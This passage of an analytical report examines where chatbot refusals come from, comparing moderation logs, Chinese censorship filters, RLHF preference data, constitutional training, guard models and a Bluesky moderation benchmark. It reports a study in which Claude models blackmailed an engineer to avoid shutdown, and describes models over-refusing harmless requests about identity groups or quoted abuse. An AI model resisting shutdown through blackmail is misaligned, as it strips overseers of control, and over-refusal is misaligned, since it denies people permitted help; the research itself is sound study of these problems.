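The services blocked questions very consistently but answers inconsistently. Counting each service separately, 349 questions led to a blocked answer at least once, but only 29 of these did so in all five attempts. This makes sense because a model words its answer differently each time and may only sometimes include something the filter catches. A tester who asks each question once could mistake this variation for a change in policy.

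The filters also treated Simplified and Traditional characters much alike, which is further evidence that they don't depend on which websites a model was trained on. But Ablove and colleagues excluded refusals by the models themselves, so their study can't show which cause matters most overall. Pan and Xu queried the models through the developers' online interfaces, where a developer can also apply a filter, so the refusal rates they measured may combine several causes.

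### The leaked dataset

A dataset that leaked in 2025 might seem to connect deletions to refusals. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found it on an unsecured server linked to Baidu, though nobody has confirmed that Baidu created it. Global Voices reports that the dataset is 300 gigabytes and contains 133,000 pieces of content.

China Media Project (2025) examined a small part of it. The data consists of articles, most of them from 2024. Each comes with the same instruction for a language model to act as a "data annotator for public sentiment management" and place the article in one of 38 categories. The stated purpose is to filter information for "public opinion monitoring services", an industry that tracks online discussion for governments and companies.

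Military matters, social developments and current affairs have the highest priority. The social developments category includes social problems and emergencies, which could lead to protests. Taiwan's political situation is the only specific example in any category.

The categories don't indicate what censors should delete. The high-priority material includes both a report on goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers, which fitted the government's message, and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge. The categories also aren't entirely consistent, since some articles about officials sentenced for corruption appear under social developments and others under current affairs.

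The dataset was evidently for finding and flagging articles that somebody wanted to monitor. It isn't a moderation log, because it doesn't record whether anyone removed an article. Nobody has shown that a developer used it to train a chatbot to refuse questions. If a developer labelled every article in the high-priority categories as something to refuse, the chatbot would learn to avoid discussing ordinary news about the army, including news that the government wants people to read.

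### Do refusals follow the deletions or the official list?

If chatbots had learned from the deletions that King and colleagues studied, they should tend to avoid discussing protests but mostly allow criticism of the government. Chatbots that learned from a list of forbidden topics should instead refuse even harmless questions about those topics.

Pan and Xu's results fit both predictions. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues and then protests and associations. It seldom refused questions about leaders and policies, and the other Chinese models were similar. This resembles the deletion pattern, but it also fits the official list, which includes subversion and separatism. A model can answer questions about leaders by repeating accounts the government has approved. Also, 12 of the 17 questions about leaders and policies were among those Pan and Xu had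 chosen as less sensitive, so a low refusal rate was likely from the start.

Their questions also can't separate criticism from collective action, because none is a request for either. Requesting information about a protest doesn't invite anyone to join one. A better test would vary the topic and the purpose of the request independently. In the table, the leader and the protest are on the official list, but the broken lifts are not.

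| Request | Prediction from deletions | Prediction from a topic list |
|---|---|---|
| Say who the leader is | Answer | Refuse |
| Write a post attacking the leader's economic policy | Answer | Refuse |
| Write a post inviting neighbours to gather about broken lifts | Refuse | Answer |
| Write a post thanking the police for calming the protest | Refuse | Refuse |

The external filters seem to work more like a list of banned topics. DeepSeek's filter blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of five attempts in every language, although the question contains no criticism or call to action. There is no comparable evidence that the models' own refusals work this way.

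A researcher could separate the causes by putting the same requests to three versions of one Chinese model: the base model, which has learned from text but has had no refusal training; the finished chat model, running on the researcher's own computer; and the company's online service. Requests that the base model can't answer point to missing text. If the base model answers a request but the finished model refuses it, the later training is responsible. If only the online service blocks a request, the cause is the service's filter.

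Even if a chatbot's refusals perfectly matched a company's deletions, that wouldn't prove the company had trained on them. The same regulator supervises social media and chatbots, so its priorities could shape both separately. Comparing companies might help. Baidu and ByteDance have years of removal records from their own platforms, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, have no large social network. All four must follow the same AI rules. If ByteDance's model refused requests about subjects that only ByteDance's moderators used to delete, and DeepSeek's model answered them, the removal records would be a much more likely explanation than the rules.

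## Comparison with reinforcement learning from human feedback

In RLHF, people called raters compare pairs of an assistant's answers, so the developer doesn't have to infer from removed posts what the assistant should refuse. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of such comparisons, from paid online workers.

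### From two answers to a trained assistant

Suppose the person who wrote the bus comment asks an assistant to draft a complaint to the bus company, quoting the slur. The model produces two answers. Answer A is a complaint that includes the slur, and answer B is an apology and a refusal to repeat offensive language.

Each entry in a moderation log contains one text, with no alternative. A moderator can only keep or remove the bus comment, while a rater comparing two responses can see that a useful complaint was possible. The rater also judges answers to a request, so the choice bears directly on when to refuse. Unlike in a log, every example in the dataset has been reviewed. Some selection remains, because Bai and colleagues left out comparisons where the rater expressed only the weakest preference. Borderline requests probably produce many of those.

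Next, a rater chooses between the answers. Anthropic gave its workers two tasks. In one, they asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful answer, which training treated as the worse one. A worker asking for help would probably choose A, because B doesn't provide any. A worker who had invented the bus story to make the model write a slur would also choose A, as the more harmful answer. The dataset would contain the same pair twice, with opposite labels.

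Moderators usually act on posts that are already public, so a slow decision can leave abuse online. Raters don't face that pressure, but many have another reason to hurry because they are paid per task. About 80% of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers are usually paid this way.

The choices then train the reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

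P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the formula predicts that 69% of raters will choose A. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. If 60% of them choose A, the best-fitting difference between their scores is 0.405.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback scores answers by comparing them, so a high score means only that an answer beats the alternatives, which may all be bad. A removal in a moderation log is at least a judgment of the post itself. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 conversations with the answers that Anthropic's workers had preferred as less harmful. In 43.7% of them, the preferred answer was still harmful and had been chosen because the other was worse. In another 44.5%, the model had failed in some way,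 for example by misunderstanding the request or producing nonsense. Only 11.8% contained a refusal on safety grounds or a helpful explanation of why the subject was harmful. One person judged each conversation, so these figures are rough.

Finally, training updates the assistant to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This can turn a modest majority into near-certainty. Suppose the original model gives A and B equally often, 60% of raters prefer A, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1. If training finds the best balance between score and penalty, it multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58, and the assistant gives A 98% of the time. A fixed threshold has a similar effect on a classifier when moderators are split 60–40.

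### Hidden context

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer a single score, as if all raters valued it equally apart from random variation. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when raters differ systematically. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income, the day of the week, or which of Anthropic's two tasks the rater was doing.

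They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each other answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons between all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. Real datasets only approximate these conditions.

Developers don't choose this rule deliberately, and it can override a minority's strong need. In this invented example, 20% of raters have reported abuse before and know that the bus company acts only on exact quotations. The other 80% find a masked word slightly more pleasant to read. The middle columns show how much each group values an answer on a scale from 0 to 10.

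| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint quoting the word | 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 60% |
| Complaint masking the word | 7 | 1 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Refusal | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 0% |

Quoting the word has the highest average value, but the reward model scores masking higher. Raters choose masking over quoting 80% of the time and over refusing every time, so masking wins 90% of its comparisons on average. With masking instead of quoting, the majority gains one point and the minority loses nine. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which an admissions chatbot learns not to mention grants for poor students because most of its users are well off.

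More comparisons wouldn't solve this, because a choice of 10 over 1 looks the same as a choice of 7 over 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone. Anthropic's interface recorded how strongly workers preferred an answer, but Bai and colleagues gave every comparison they kept the same weight. Giving strong preferences more weight could let a few people with extreme demands outweigh everyone else. If raters differ only through random noise that affects all answers alike, the Borda ranking generally matches the average.

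The Borda count also makes the result depend on which answers the developer includes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer quoting, then masking, then refusing, while 40% prefer masking, then refusing, then quoting. If raters compare only the two complaints, quoting wins by 60% to 40%. If the developer adds the refusal, which no rater ranks first, masking wins with a count of 70% against 60% for quoting, because everyone prefers masking to refusing.

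As in RLHF, a classifier trained on a moderation log averages over hidden context, and a removal decision doesn't record how strongly the moderator felt. But Reddit's logs name the moderator, so a developer can model individual differences, whereas preference datasets often combine raters' choices anonymously.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of mixing Anthropic's two tasks by training reward models on the helpfulness comparisons, the harmlessness comparisons, or both. They then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into misbehaving.

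| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both scores helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, so a very helpful answer can score highest even if it is harmful. The last row shows a remedy, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer and the developer uses the low end. This penalises answers that do well on one task and badly on the other.

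The complaint quoting the slur is such an answer, so cautious scoring might well make an assistant refuse to write it. The helpfulness test used requests from the helpfulness dataset, so it wouldn't reveal much about borderline requests. Recording the context is a safer remedy. PKU-SafeRLHF, another preference dataset, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety.

### How far raters agree

Raters hired to compare model answers are not obviously more consistent than moderators. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, after OpenAI had screened them and given them detailed instructions. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among human raters approached 80%. Moderators in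 the two studies described earlier agreed about as often or more, although comparing two answers is a different task from moderating content.

Some ratings may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, and may answer differently months later. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

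Consistency checks can miss differences in how raters interpret a word. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. Each can rate consistently, and training would still treat their different readings as a difference in values.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared raters' choices with 21 principles for chatbots. GPT-4o judged which of two answers better fitted each principle. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, Anthropic's raters chose the other answer 28.9% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF the figure was 14.4%. Neither set of raters had worked from these 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, so not all of these choices were mistakes.

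Reward models trained on the Anthropic data went against the principles in 21% to 23% of such pairs, less often than the raters did. Some of the raters' errors evidently cancelled out. A consistent bias wouldn't cancel out this way, and neither would a hidden priority in a large moderation log.

Buyl and colleagues also found that reward models can closely match how raters rank conflicting principles, but that RLHF may not transfer this ranking to the assistant. But they tested this by asking each assistant to pick the better of two answers, and an assistant might rank principles differently when it judges answers than when it writes them.

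### What the datasets reward

Researchers can look for hidden priorities in raters' choices, much as they have in subreddits' removals. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) does this for seven preference datasets. The software represents the difference between two answers as a list of numbers, then breaks that list down into a few recurring features. A language model describes each feature in words. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

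| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual descriptions or roleplay | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

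The datasets conflict over refusals. Anthropic's workers disliked answers that went along with violent or illegal requests, while visitors to LMArena, a website where people compare models on their own prompts, disliked refusals more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and found that many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests and that the answer visitors preferred was often unsafe. Developers commonly mix preference datasets, and a reward model trained on both of these would learn from contradictory judgments about when to refuse.

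The result for sustainability shows how a reward model could learn a priority that the raters didn't have. About three quarters of the raters in Community Alignment described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the result. In the examples that Movva and colleagues read, sustainability had nothing to do with the request. A reward model could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant, much as a classifier trained on r/fantasyfootball could learn to penalise requests for advice.

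These features are correlations, and on average they achieved only about two thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes another method, which turns preference data into a list of readable principles. According to Movva and colleagues, that method missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena.

### When a model does the rating

Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly have a language model choose the better answer. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested whether model judges treat refusals as people do. The study used 49,938 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each pair responding to the same prompt. A classifier separated ethical refusals, such as those citing possible harm, from technical refusals, such as those citing a lack of access to current news. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then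 judged the same pairs that users had judged.

Users preferred an ethical refusal to the other answer 8% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. These figures exaggerate the gap because the models rated far fewer pairs as ties than users did, so the next table leaves out ties.

| Judge | Ethical refusals that won | Technical refusals that won |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 14% | 26% |
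| Llama 3 70B | 32% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 31% |

The judges differed little on technical refusals, so the models weren't simply more tolerant of unhelpful answers. With every judge, ethical refusals still lost more often than they won. The gap between users and models on ethical refusals also remained after Pasch adjusted for answer length and similarity to the prompt.

Pasch suggests that the models had learned from their own safety training to value ethical refusals, but couldn't observe that training. The study also doesn't show whether the users or the models were right. The users had written the prompts, so they had reason to dislike being refused, and some of them wanted toxic content. Pasch didn't separate false refusals from justified ones, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o would have favored refusing the bus complaint. Both models used as judges are also well behind today's models.

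If a developer uses such a judge to label training data, the way it rates refusals affects the reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the win and loss rates, puts an ethical refusal about 1.9 points below the competing answer when users judge, but only about 0.5 points below when GPT-4o does. A refusal that gained one point for some other quality, such as a polite tone, would then score above the competing answer under GPT-4o's labels but still below it under users' labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels would push the assistant towards refusing in those cases.

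The developer might not notice, because a judge can agree with people on most pairs and still differ from them on refusals. In *TaP*, people and model judges agreed around 80% of the time or more, reaching 90% in one comparison. But fewer than 3% of the answers in Pasch's data were ethical refusals, so even a large disagreement about them would barely change the overall agreement rate. Adding more model judges may not help, because the models in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and a majority vote would not remove a bias they share.

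An assistant trained on these labels might later judge its successor's answers. Pasch warns that this could make one view of responsible behaviour self-reinforcing, though the study didn't train any models to test this.

### Collecting the ratings again

The main argument for RLHF over moderation logs is that developers commission the ratings and can therefore correct them. If raters misunderstand an instruction, the developer can rewrite it and ask again. The developer can also repeat questions to find inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Developers can do neither with a log from 2018, and paying people to relabel it amounts to collecting new ratings.

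Some evidence suggests that corrections work. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which voters had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. On a safety test where guessing would score 25%, the reward model's accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. Anthropic also collected new comparisons for about five weeks, using models that it updated roughly weekly. But all 22,000 comparisons were about helpfulness, so they did not correct what its workers had taught the model about harm.

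New ratings also reflect the priorities of whoever writes the instructions. When helpfulness conflicted with avoiding harm, OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness first in the training data, but harmlessness and truthfulness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore label the same pair of responses in opposite ways without changing their mind. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI also selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers, which makes high agreement less reassuring.

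The wording of the instructions can decide a borderline case. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes the question ["Is this response offensive or discriminatory?"] in its instructions for a model that judges harmlessness. These instructions make no exception for quotation, so a judge could reasonably mark the bus complaint as harmful. OpenAI's instructions for its moderation classifier exempt commentary, so the same complaint should pass under them.

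If the instructions are vague, the problem remains because the raters decide instead. Anthropic mostly let its workers decide what counted as harmful, and early in the project about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, used a broader group of 3,603 raters in five countries, who followed their own opinions instead of a rulebook.

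Even then, raters can only choose between the answers they see. For PRISM, researchers sampled answers from 21 models, and the answers often differed in whether they engaged with a controversial question at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, and these differed more in content. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can't measure preferences about a feature that doesn't vary among its answers. If every answer to the bus request masked the slur, raters couldn't indicate that quoting it was better.

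Written instructions have one advantage over a moderator's hidden priority, which is that outsiders can read them and object if the developer publishes them. The effect of the prompts is harder to see. Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts, and "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, where workers were trying to provoke the model, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data.

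Chehbouni and colleagues trained small, older models on this dataset and asked them harmless questions about discrimination, changing only the name of the group. A version of GPT-2 refused 92% of the questions about African Americans and 88% about Hispanic people, but 30% about young people and 20% about older people. The researchers counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, so some of these replies may have been expressions of confusion. When they removed every training example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals fell for almost all the groups.

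This is collateral suppression without moderators, and it resembles how OpenAI's classifier learned to flag "all immigrants." Asking new raters to judge the same prompts probably wouldn't fix it, even if they made no mistakes. The developer would also need to add ordinary, harmless requests that mention these groups, with helpful answers for the raters to prefer.

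## Comparison with training on written principles

Constitutional training keeps the later steps of RLHF but replaces the raters' judgements about harm with those of a model guided by written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They used human ratings only to make their assistant helpful.

### From a principle to a trained assistant

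The first stage produces demonstrations. Bai and colleagues took a model trained only to be helpful, which often complies with harmful requests, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these and a model had generated the rest. The researchers then told the model to criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite it. They did this four times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, but in its revised answer it calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. The researchers trained a fresh model on the revisions, together with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

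In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chooses between them according to one of 16 principles. One principle is to choose the answer that is less harmful and more like what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. These choices, together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, train a reward model, and the remaining steps are the same as in RLHF.

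The label for each comparison is the feedback model's probability, so a close call can be labeled 0.6 rather than 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the assistant learned to give more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of about 4.6 between the two scores, and a label of 0.6 to a difference of about 0.4.

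One of the instructions tells the model to identify specific ways in which its answer is harmful, racist, sexist or illegal, wording that implies there is something to find. If the answer is a complaint to the bus company that quotes the slur, the model might well call the quotation racist and mask the word. Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although the revised answers were generally less harmful. An assistant could learn from such revisions never to quote abuse, even though nobody wrote that rule.

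Online workers judged the finished assistant less harmful than RLHF models that were about equally helpful, and it almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because Anthropic had told these workers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the RLHF model for harmlessness was trained on older ratings that probably rewarded evasion. Giving human raters new instructions might have produced some of the same improvement in the RLHF model.

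With too much training, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, though the researchers didn't measure by how much. A developer can correct this kind of fault by editing a sentence and having the model relabel the examples, without paying people to do it.

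### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic now uses a much longer document, Claude's 20,000-word constitution, in both supervised and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible answers. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic cautions that Claude may not always live up to the document. OpenAI has a related method, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall its written safety policy and reason about it before answering.

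The best evidence on whether explanations help comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged over three such tests.

| Extra training | Misbehaved |
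|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

All the examples in the second row show the right behaviour, but they helped only a little. Adding ethical reasoning to the answers helped much more. The advice conversations in the last row worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used one twenty-eighth as much text, although in these conversations the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

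Training on dilemmas like those in the test also did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's audit. To produce that advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

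Most entries in a moderation log resemble the examples in the second row of the table, because they record what a moderator did without explaining why. If the result carries over, a model trained on the log could learn to handle familiar posts without learning the judgement behind the decisions. It could still pick up a habit of refusing, which can apply to any request, without the understanding of purpose needed to decide when to refuse. This is compatible with López-Ávila and colleagues' finding that refusals on one political topic spread to many other subjects.

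Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work. The answers that included explanations may also have been better in other ways, and the experiments used only one company's models. In December 2026 Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So explanations seem to help, but a developer can't assume that a model will apply them in every context.

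Written explanations can also change what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents discussing the principles the models were supposed to follow, and then on examples of good behaviour. Models trained on different documents could learn different values from identical examples. If a moderation log fits both a ban on a slur and a ban on racist attacks, a document explaining the intended rule might determine which one the model learns. Nobody seems to have tried this with a moderation log. A document that sets a bad priority could presumably steer the model just as easily.

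### Guard models that read the policy

A developer can also supply the policy when the model is in use, instead of training the model on one policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a guard model of this kind that can run on a single consumer graphics card. They report that it was at least as accurate as much larger models of the time in seven areas of harm.

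They trained it with what they call contradictory examples, in which the right label for a text depends on the policy paired with it. Suppose one policy bans a slur even in quotation, while another allows quoting it. The bus comment is labeled "remove" under the first policy and "keep" under the second, so a model that ignores the policy must get one of them wrong. A single subreddit's log can't provide this contrast, because its decisions come with only one set of rules. Combining logs from several subreddits would provide it only if their moderators had followed the written rules.

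Chakrabarti and colleagues aimed for unambiguous policies and labels, so their results reveal little about how the model handles vague rules.

Old labels can also influence a model that reads policies. For *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a guard model to reason about whichever policy appears in its prompt. The training data covers 167 policies from 19 lists of harms. The reward depends on whether the model gives the right verdict and category in the right format, but not on whether its reasoning is sound. A verdict counts as right if it matches the label in an existing dataset such as WildGuard or Aegis. If the annotators of such a dataset had wrongly marked quoted slurs as unsafe, the model would get a higher reward for agreeing with them and citing a policy as justification.

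The guard model's first examples of reasoning had a similar weakness, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 1,383 explanations after the researchers had shown it the correct labels. So when a guard model cites a rule, that rule may not have led to its verdict.

### Rules and past decisions on Bluesky

The most direct comparison of rules with past decisions uses ModerationBench, a test made from 4,000 posts on the social network Bluesky. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave language models either Bluesky's rules or examples of its earlier decisions. They put the examples in the prompt rather than training the models on them, so the results are only indirect evidence about training on a log.

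Bluesky's moderation service attaches tags such as "porn", "rude" and "threat" to posts. Software applies the tags for sexual content, nudity, gore and self-harm, and human moderators apply those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. A tagged post doesn't always break a rule, since Bluesky allows tagged adult content that is consensual. In this study, an "unsafe" post is one that deserves a tag.

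Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements. Each group had 1,000 posts.

| Posts | Unsafe, according to the researchers | Tagged by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Tagged by Bluesky | 83.7% | 100% |
| Untagged, but very similar to the tagged posts | 34.6% | 0% |
| From verified organisations | 0% | 0% |

If a developer used Bluesky's tags as training labels, about one in six of the "remove" examples would be wrong by the researchers' standard, as would about one in three of the "keep" examples that most resemble them. Errors in those "keep" examples could be especially harmful because a classifier needs posts near the line to learn where it is. The one-in-three figure applies only to posts chosen for their similarity to tagged ones, and it doesn't show whether Bluesky's moderators had seen and approved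 these posts or had never looked at them.

The next table shows how three models did on the random posts. Precision is the share of a model's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of unsafe posts it caught. In the "rules" columns, the models received Bluesky's full policy. In the "decisions" columns, they received short definitions and typical examples of tagged posts, along with some safe posts.

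| Model | Precision, rules | Recall, rules | F1, rules | Precision, decisions | Recall, decisions | F1, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Bluesky's own system had an F1 of 0.22. All of its tags on the random posts were correct, but it caught only 12% of the unsafe ones. The sample has so few unsafe posts that a single post changes recall by about four percentage points, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is not meaningful.

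The F1 scores of the other two models, Gemma and GPT-5.6, changed little, but past decisions made both models catch many more unsafe posts and also flag more harmless ones. When Gemma had examples in its prompt, about seven in ten of the posts it flagged were harmless. This may be partly because the examples took up so much space that Gemma had to judge each post in three rounds, one for each group of tags, and a flag in any round counted.

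Examples were also more expensive. Running the whole test on GPT-5.6 cost about $63 with the full rules and about $2,000 with typical examples.

In *Decoding the Rule Book*, by contrast, classifiers trained on removals did better than ChatGPT with the written rules. The results probably differ because that study counted the moderators' decisions as correct, while ModerationBench uses the researchers' reading of the definitions. Written rules should help more when the aim is to match a careful reading of them. A developer who wanted to predict what Bluesky's moderators would do, including their habits, might still do better by training on their past decisions.

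### Why detailed rules reduced over-flagging

Majumdar and colleagues split Bluesky's policy into short definitions of the tags, general guidelines that explain the principles, and detailed rules. With only the definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers did. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The general guidelines had a smaller and less consistent effect.

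This is probably because a definition describes what to flag, while the detailed rules also describe what to leave alone. Bluesky's definition of "rude" covers crude language without a constructive purpose. A post swearing at a broken printer might fit that definition, but the detailed rules exempt crude language that doesn't attack a person or group. The researchers found some support for this explanation when they asked the models to quote the rules behind their verdicts. On posts that Gemma labeled rude and another model, Qwen 3.5, labeled safe, Gemma more often quoted the definition and Qwen more often quoted the exceptions.

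However, Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had Claude write these detailed rules from the documentation of Bluesky's image-recognition software. They also took some phrases about rudeness, intolerance and threats from the company's transparency report. The researchers had written guidelines for their own judgements, covering cases such as figurative violent language and political criticism, and the detailed rules make exceptions for similar cases. Part of the improvement may therefore come from telling the models how the researchers had handled difficult posts.

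### Why the most similar precedents did worst

Past decisions were least useful as examples when they were chosen for their similarity to the post under review. Majumdar and colleagues compared this method with choosing examples at random and by how typical they were of each tag. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts that the models flagged was 28.7% with the most similar examples, 17.2% with random ones and 13.6% with typical ones.

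Incorrect rudeness flags more than doubled, from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the most similar ones. The researchers suggest that the models matched superficial features such as words and images. Gemini was an exception, flagging less than 6% of the random posts whichever examples it was given.

The choice of safe examples probably made the problem worse. For each tag, the prompt contained the ten most similar tagged posts, but it contained only ten safe posts in total, all from verified organisations such as universities and news media. If the post under review were the bus comment, many of the tagged examples might contain the same slur, while the safe ones would be more like press releases. The prompt would then contain several reasons to flag the comment and no example of a harmless post that quotes abuse. Samory's classifiers, trained on bland "keep" examples, had the same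 problem.

So the experiment doesn't show that similar precedents are harmful in themselves. A fairer test would include similar posts that a moderator had read and approved.

### How Llama Guard fared

Majumdar and colleagues also compared Llama Guard 4, a guard model trained on a fixed list of harms, with Llama 4, the general-purpose model it came from. On random posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, while Llama 4 scored 0.44 with the same policy.

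With its own list, Llama Guard flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations, all of which the researchers considered safe, and caught only 53% of the unsafe posts among those that Bluesky had tagged. When given Bluesky's policy, it flagged about 4% of the organisations' posts and caught 61% of the unsafe ones. But it still missed many insults that the policy explicitly covers, which suggests that it kept applying what it had learned in training.

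Llama Guard was trained to screen conversations with AI systems rather than social media posts, and it is smaller than Llama 4. Still, the result should worry developers who hope to train a guard model on a moderation log and correct its behavior later with a written policy.

Shieldstral, a newer guard model designed to follow whatever policy it receives, also did poorly. It caught 96% of the unsafe random posts but flagged 34% of all random posts. It has 3 billion parameters, compared with 24 billion for the general-purpose model that did better, so its size may explain part of the gap.

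### Where unstated priorities return

Outsiders can read and criticise published principles but can't see why developers chose them or what was left out. Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally, for research purposes, and wrote that a larger group of stakeholders should develop future versions. They also argue that developers can't avoid choosing some principles, even if those principles stay hidden.

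Besides the principles, the researchers' prompts included worked examples of criticisms, revisions and choices between answers. These examples are precedents that could settle questions the principles leave open. Anthropic published them, but a company that published only its principles would be withholding part of what guided the model.

Some priorities enter through vague words. For the bus complaint, being "polite" might mean masking the slur, while being "ethical" might mean quoting it so that the company takes the complaint seriously. The principle doesn't rank the two, so the feedback model has to. If it usually puts politeness first, the assistant will learn to do the same, which nobody could have predicted from the principle alone.

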